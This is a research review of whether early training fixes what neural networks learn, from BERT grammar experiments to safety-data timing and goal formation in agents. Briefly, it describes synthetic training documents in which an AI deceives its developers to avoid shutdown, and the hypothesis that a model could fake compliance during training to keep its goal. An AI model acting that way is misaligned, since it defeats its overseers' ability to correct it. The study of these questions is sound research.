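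Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Removing features from a finished model shows that it now depends on them, but not that they had to form early. If something had blocked them during the first 1,000 steps, the model might have built equivalents later. Their suggestion that early features seed later ones also rests on correlation. In the smaller model, the long-lasting features and those below them in the hierarchy grew from 31% of active features at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. But overlapping activity doesn't show that one feature gave rise to another.

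### Suppressing a grammatical structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's attention heads determine which other words the network uses when it processes a given word. In normal training, some heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measured it by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often that head pointed to the right word.

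This score jumped around step 20,000, and the loss dropped steeply. Shortly afterwards, the network became much better at grammar tests, which check, for example, whether it gives a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence with "himself".

Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure by adding a penalty to the loss. For each pair of grammatically linked words, the penalty was proportional to the strongest attention any head gave to the link. In some runs they applied the penalty throughout training, and in others they removed it at a chosen step. They also tried rewarding this attention instead. The table gives averages over three seeds. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar tests.

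| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Networks under permanent suppression adopted a competing strategy at about step 6,000 and briefly had a lower loss than normal networks. They seem to have relied on distant context instead of nearby words. Their ability to fill in a missing word improved in long passages before short ones, and their attention depended less on how far away a word was. But by step 300,000, their loss was only about what normal networks had reached at step 100,000, and their grammar had not improved.

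Rewarding syntactic attention helped at first but led to the highest loss of all, which suggests that too much syntactic attention displaces other useful strategies.

Unlike a typical deficit, brief suppression helped syntactic attention form. After 3,000 suppressed steps, it emerged sooner and more strongly than usual, perhaps because patterns the network had learned in the meantime helped it develop. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in syntactic attention, and eventually eliminated it. Overall performance was worst when the penalty was lifted at around step 6,000, just as the competing strategy was forming. Lifting it later did less harm to overall performance, but syntactic attention did not recover.

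A normal network can still acquire syntactic attention at step 20,000, but a network that has already adopted the competing strategy apparently can't, even though that strategy appears much earlier. The number of training steps alone can't explain this difference. The suppressed networks hadn't stopped learning in general either, since they kept improving at shorter and shorter passages after step 6,000. This is the clearest sign in the three studies that the critical period for one feature can end while other features are still forming.

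It is less clear that the window closes permanently. Chen and colleagues write that the competing strategy ends a critical period, but elsewhere they note that the network learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as they allow it, which would not count as a critical period, and that the effect fades in longer training. The first remark can apply only to brief suppression. The second rests on networks suppressed for 3,000 steps, whose small advantage was no longer significant at step 300,000. For networks released later, the paper reports comparisons only at step 100,000 or over the first 50,000 steps after release, so some of these networks may still have been catching up.

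The learning rate was still about 90% of its peak at step 100,000, so its decline can't explain the failure to recover. But the rate rose gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, so the first 3,000 steps amount to only about 450 steps at the full rate, and the first 6,000 to about 1,800. Under a different schedule, the window would probably close at a different step.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than grammar, because grammatically linked words are often close together and penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. Penalising attention to equally close but grammatically unrelated words would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that what matters may be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. Among 25 normally trained BERT models, those with more syntactic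 attention were no better at grammar, so the evidence that it matters comes mainly from training with the penalty.

### What closes a feature's window

The strict single-window hypothesis, that nothing new can form after an early stage of training, is hard to defend. Park and colleagues' image networks began using a texture cue within an epoch of it becoming informative, and small transformers can replace in-context learning with another strategy late in training. A weaker version could still be true, in which features form later but temporarily disrupting them has no lasting effect.

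None of the three studies in this section rules out a late window for a late feature, because none disrupted a feature that normally forms late. Syntactic attention appears about 2% of the way through the million steps Chen and colleagues had planned. Frequency 101 leads after three epochs. Stecher and colleagues' definition excludes late features. The direct evidence that a late feature has a late window still comes from deep linear networks, where separate features hardly interact.

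The results fit better with a separate window for each competition between features. A feature's window would close once a rival corrects the errors that the feature could have corrected, which may happen before the feature is visible. In the linear networks, an early block determined which pathway would carry features that the network learned only much later. In BERT, the competing strategy can prevent syntactic attention from developing, and can do so thousands of steps before it would normally appear. LeDoux's definition, which ties the window to the time when a feature is forming, would place the window too late in both cases.

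Even so, a network could behave as if it had a single window if many later features depend on a few early ones. BERT got worse at grammar when Chen and colleagues suppressed only its syntactic attention. Pythia's text-encoding features might be a more extreme case, since almost everything else in a language model relies on reading the text correctly, but nobody in that study blocked them during training. Some early features may also matter only temporarily. According to Chen and colleagues, Ranadive and colleagues found in 2023 that units that respond selectively to one class are necessary early in training but not later.

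Each of the three studies comes from a single team and uses networks that are small by current standards. Still, the penalty on attention could provide the missing comparison with a moderate amount of compute. Applying it for 3,000 steps, starting at step 15,000, 50,000 or 150,000, would show whether syntactic attention survives a disruption once it has formed. A second series of experiments would have to target a structure that normally appears around step 100,000. If disrupting that structure at step 100,000 did lasting harm while syntactic attention recovered from the same disruption, the two would have separate critical periods.

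## Does early training also fix the behaviour of language models and agents?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. A shorter stage on better text, called midtraining, often follows. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training is a small part of the total training, so it matters whether pretraining has already fixed how the model will behave. We can't tell from the early features that Stecher and colleagues found in Pythia, because many of the most important ones handle basic text processing.

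### A wrapper over old abilities

In 2023 there was good evidence that fine-tuning changes surprisingly little. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either compiled a program into the weights or trained the network on an artificial grammar. One network could count a particular letter in a string, say *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*s, and in some runs every fine-tuning string had the same number of extra *b*s compared with *a*s. If there were always two more *b*s, the network could get every fine-tuning answer right by counting the *a*s and adding 2. A network that did this would answer six instead of nine on a new string with four *a*s and nine *b*s.

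Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a small step, which they call a wrapper, on top of the network's old ability. The wrapper often occupied only a few weights or units, and removing them brought the old behaviour back. A probe could still read the original answer from the network's activity. Retraining the network on some of the pretraining data restored the old ability after a few gradient steps. They warn that harmless fine-tuning could remove a model's safety training in the same way.

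As is common, their fine-tuning used learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. Small steps may leave in place old mechanisms that larger steps would disrupt, as in the box experiments by Lubana and colleagues.

Later research on full-sized language models suggests something similar. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. The finding doesn't show whether it matters when in pretraining a model acquires a tendency.

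### Reading about AI early or late

Tice and colleagues varied when models were trained on text about the behaviour of AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI acted as its developers would want in one set of documents and did something harmful in the other, such as deceiving them to avoid a shutdown. Some models were trained on these documents throughout, some only during midtraining (the last 9%), and some only in an extra stage that made up the last 1%.

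The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices, so random guessing would give 50%. Every prompt identified the model as an AI.

| Documents added | Good examples, before post-training | Good examples, after | Harmful examples, before post-training | Harmful examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 | 41.0 | 44.7 | 41.0 |
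| Throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Last 1% only | 0.9 | 14.4 | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Before post-training, the documents had more effect the later they came, which is the opposite of what a critical period would produce. This is partly because the late documents were more concentrated. They made up half of the text in the last 1% of training, while in midtraining the same 500 million tokens were spread over 50 billion. The learning rate also went back up to three quarters of its original peak for the last stage, so training on the late documents made large updates to the model.

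The effect of timing is less clear after post-training. Models given good examples throughout training did best, but they had read 11 times as many of the documents, and models given good examples in the last 1% of training came within two points. Models given harmful examples throughout training made fewer harmful choices after post-training than models given no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The result could also be due to chance, since they trained only one model per schedule and their error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompt.

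The effect of the good examples clearly survived post-training, but post-training may have done little to counteract it. Its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. Data that rarely involve a behaviour do little to change it, as with the yellow square in the experiments by Salman and colleagues.

Also, none of the schedules stopped early, so even the models trained on the documents from the start were still being trained on them at the end of midtraining. Testing for a critical period would require adding the documents only early on, for example in the first tenth of pretraining, and measuring how much of their effect remained at the end.

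### When to start teaching safety

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. One group of models read only safe text throughout. For the other three groups, the researchers added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They introduced this material from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. In some runs they also inserted a special marker into unsafe text.

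The best starting point depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary random sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both right after pretraining and after instruction training. The models that had read only safe text were the least safe right after pretraining. After one more epoch of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contains nothing about safety, starting at about 20% worked best.

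The marker makes another method possible. The model develops ten continuations in parallel, and the method repeatedly discards the half that are most likely to lead to the marker. With this method, starting at the very beginning was generally safest. (There was an exception even here. Against an attack that searches for a string of characters that breaks down refusals, starting at 20% or 60% was better.)

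A model can therefore train on 360 billion tokens without any of these safety examples and still learn from them as well as, or better than, a model that had them from the start. This is evidence against an early critical period for learning to refuse harmful requests, at least within the first 60% of pretraining.

An early start did affect the representation. The earlier the safety data began, the more cleanly a probe on the last layer separated safe from unsafe text, especially when the data included the marker. But models that started at the beginning also trained with safety data for 2.5 times as long as models that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this difference and reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That is a reasonable answer for the behaviour, but not for the probe, which did separate the text better in models that received more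 safety data. As with the documents about AI, every model that received safety data kept receiving them until the end of training.

### A forgotten first language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied speech recognition networks that stop receiving their early training data. They modelled the study on children adopted from abroad, who lose their first language completely but can later relearn its sounds faster than other people. They trained networks with 109 million weights to transcribe English, French or German, then switched abruptly to another of these languages after 3,400 to 8,400 updates, when the networks had a basic command of the first.

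Judged by behaviour, the networks that went from German to French quickly lost everything they had learned about German, and the early training did not harm their French. Within 4,000 updates, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%, about what the researchers measured when they replaced the audio signal with a shuffled one (25.4%). Their French accuracy ended at 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for networks that had only learned French.

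The representation still contained a trace of German. Plantinga and colleagues played 500 German recordings to each network and compared which recordings produced similar activity. They scored each network's resemblance to a German network on a scale where 0% is the resemblance between networks trained on different languages and 100% is the resemblance between networks trained on the same language. In the first four of the 12 layers that process the sound, the networks that had forgotten German still scored 8.3%. Higher layers had almost no trace. Networks that had started with English instead of German scored 6.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so much of the trace may come from sounds that English and German share.

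Relearning gave a clearer result. Networks that had learned German and then French needed 14.3% fewer updates to reach 70% accuracy in German than networks that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than those that had started with English. When the researchers swapped layers between the German-to-French and French-only networks, swapping the first four reduced this advantage the most. They argue that the lowest layers are hard to change because all the layers above depend on them.

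More early training did not always leave a larger trace. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace grew from about 4% to 8% as training on the first language increased from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, but it had begun to shrink by 8,400. With English followed by French, it kept growing. The learning rate took 12,000 updates to rise to its full value, so a longer first stage also meant larger steps. The rate never fell afterwards, so a shrinking learning rate cannot explain why the trace lasted.

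In the wrapper experiments, Jain and colleagues could restore an old ability in a few steps. Here the networks had to repeat about 86% of the work, which suggests that training at the full rate had overwritten most of their German. Some of that work may have gone into the layers that produce the written text, which also had to relearn German. Still, part of the networks' representation stayed the same even though their behaviour changed completely.

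### Does longer pretraining make a model harder to change?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining makes a model's abilities easier to damage, whereas gradual entrenchment would make them harder to remove. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse at answering science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy trained on half as many tokens.

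All these copies came from a single run with a changing learning rate, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At first, pretraining improves a model faster than it makes the model fragile, but with enough pretraining the fragility outweighs the improvement, and the fine-tuned model gets worse. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining could make a larger OLMo model less stable.

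"Harder to fine-tune" refers largely to the abilities a model loses during fine-tuning. Versions of OLMo-1B that were pretrained for longer scored higher on an image task after being fine-tuned to process images, but their older abilities declined more. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce this loss, but they also limit how much the model can learn.

They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion training tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the onset depends on this ratio, OLMo-7B was not trained nearly long enough to show the decline.

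### Two routes to the same setting

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for lasting effects within post-training. The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of them preferred. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the other answer, both measured from a fixed reference model. The loss is then

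log(1 + e<sup>−βΔ</sup>),

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Pollanen describes a higher β as stronger alignment pressure. The term is debatable, because doubling β halves the Δ that gives the same loss, so the model has less reason to depart from the reference.

Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, by two routes that both ended at β = 0.01. The direct route was 200 steps at 0.01, and the detour was 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The model was then scored on small sets of test questions by how much more probable it made the right answer than a wrong one, so a positive score means it gave the right answer a higher probability. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

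| Test | Direct route | Detour | *p*-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a state that depends on the path taken to reach it, and concludes that the detour caused losses that lowering β did not repair. But the detour also had twice as many steps, and the extra training alone might have lowered the scores. The study did not include a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 throughout to check this. In a separate series of runs with one seed, the logic score was −0.02 after 200 steps at β = 0.02. The detour's final score was lower, so there is no sign that its extra 200 steps at β = 0.01 started a recovery, and they may have lowered the score further.

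A second statistical test of the logic scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gave *p* = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs. The test uses only the direction and rank of the differences, and five pairs allow 32 combinations of directions, so *p* can't fall below 2/32 even when all five differences point the same way, as they did here. The result therefore disagrees with the first test less than it seems to. More seeds would help, particularly as the scores vary widely. For resistance to false claims, for example, the single-seed series gave +1.25 at the setting where the direct route averaged −0.75.

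Even with a fair comparison, a difference after 200 steps, which covered only 800 pairs of answers, would not prove that the difference is permanent. Continuing both routes at 0.01 for several thousand steps would show whether the scores converge.

### Primacy bias and resets

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. It collects its own training data, usually stores them in a replay buffer, and trains on them repeatedly. Early in training, the buffer holds only the agent's first, unskilled attempts, and a network that fits these too closely may learn poorly from later data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues, named this problem the primacy bias.

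The remedy is to periodically give some or all of the network's layers new random weights while keeping the buffer of stored data. This improved results on a wide range of tasks, with images or simple measurements as input, in both deep and shallow networks. It also worked where weight penalties and dropout (switching off random units during training) did not overcome the bias. The new weights learn well from the stored data, so the obstacle must have been the old weights rather than a shortage of useful experience.

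Later research treats the primacy bias as one case of a broader loss of plasticity. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn. They counter this by continually reinitializing a small share of little-used units, which disrupts the network less than a full reset.

These studies measure how much reward an agent earns or how well it learns, not what goal it has learned to pursue. A reset wouldn't necessarily change that goal. If two goals have earned the same reward throughout the stored experience, retraining on that experience won't favour either through reward, and the agent will probably learn the easier one again.

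### Intended goals and proxy goals

Suppose an agent earns a reward for picking up a key, and in every training level the key lies beside a lamp. The agent could learn the intended goal of going to keys, or the proxy goal of going to lamps. Either goal earns full reward in training, so telling them apart requires conflict examples, which here are new levels where the key and the lamp are far apart.

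None of the studies in this section determines when in training an agent settles between an intended goal and a proxy, though such a test may exist elsewhere in the large literature on reinforcement learning. For language models, Tice and colleagues write that goal formation "remains understudied" and leave it to future work. The experiments would be simple in a small simulated world. In a branching experiment, researchers would count how often copies of the agent go to the lamp in the new levels. In a switching experiment, they would move the agent to levels that separate the key from the lamp, keep the learning rate constant, and measure how long the agent takes to change.

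We can't infer when an agent's preferences settle from the timing in image classifiers, because a classifier receives the same images whatever it has learned, while an agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets. An agent that heads for lamps may never go near a key elsewhere, and so never learn that the key brings a reward. Its early preference could then last even if the environment contains many potential conflict examples. But random exploration could also lead the agent to the key late in training and overturn a preference that had seemed settled. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

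A capable language model might also preserve a goal deliberately. Tice and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a model could recognise that it is in training and behave as its developers want so that training doesn't change its goal. They suggest that good examples in pretraining might help by bringing the model close to the intended values before post-training begins, but they did not test this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly conjectures that alignment training can't correct an initial mistake in models that behave identically during that training. Both ideas rely on there being no errors left to correct, which is the condition that made feature choices permanent in the simpler networks. Neither specifies how early in training such a goal would form.
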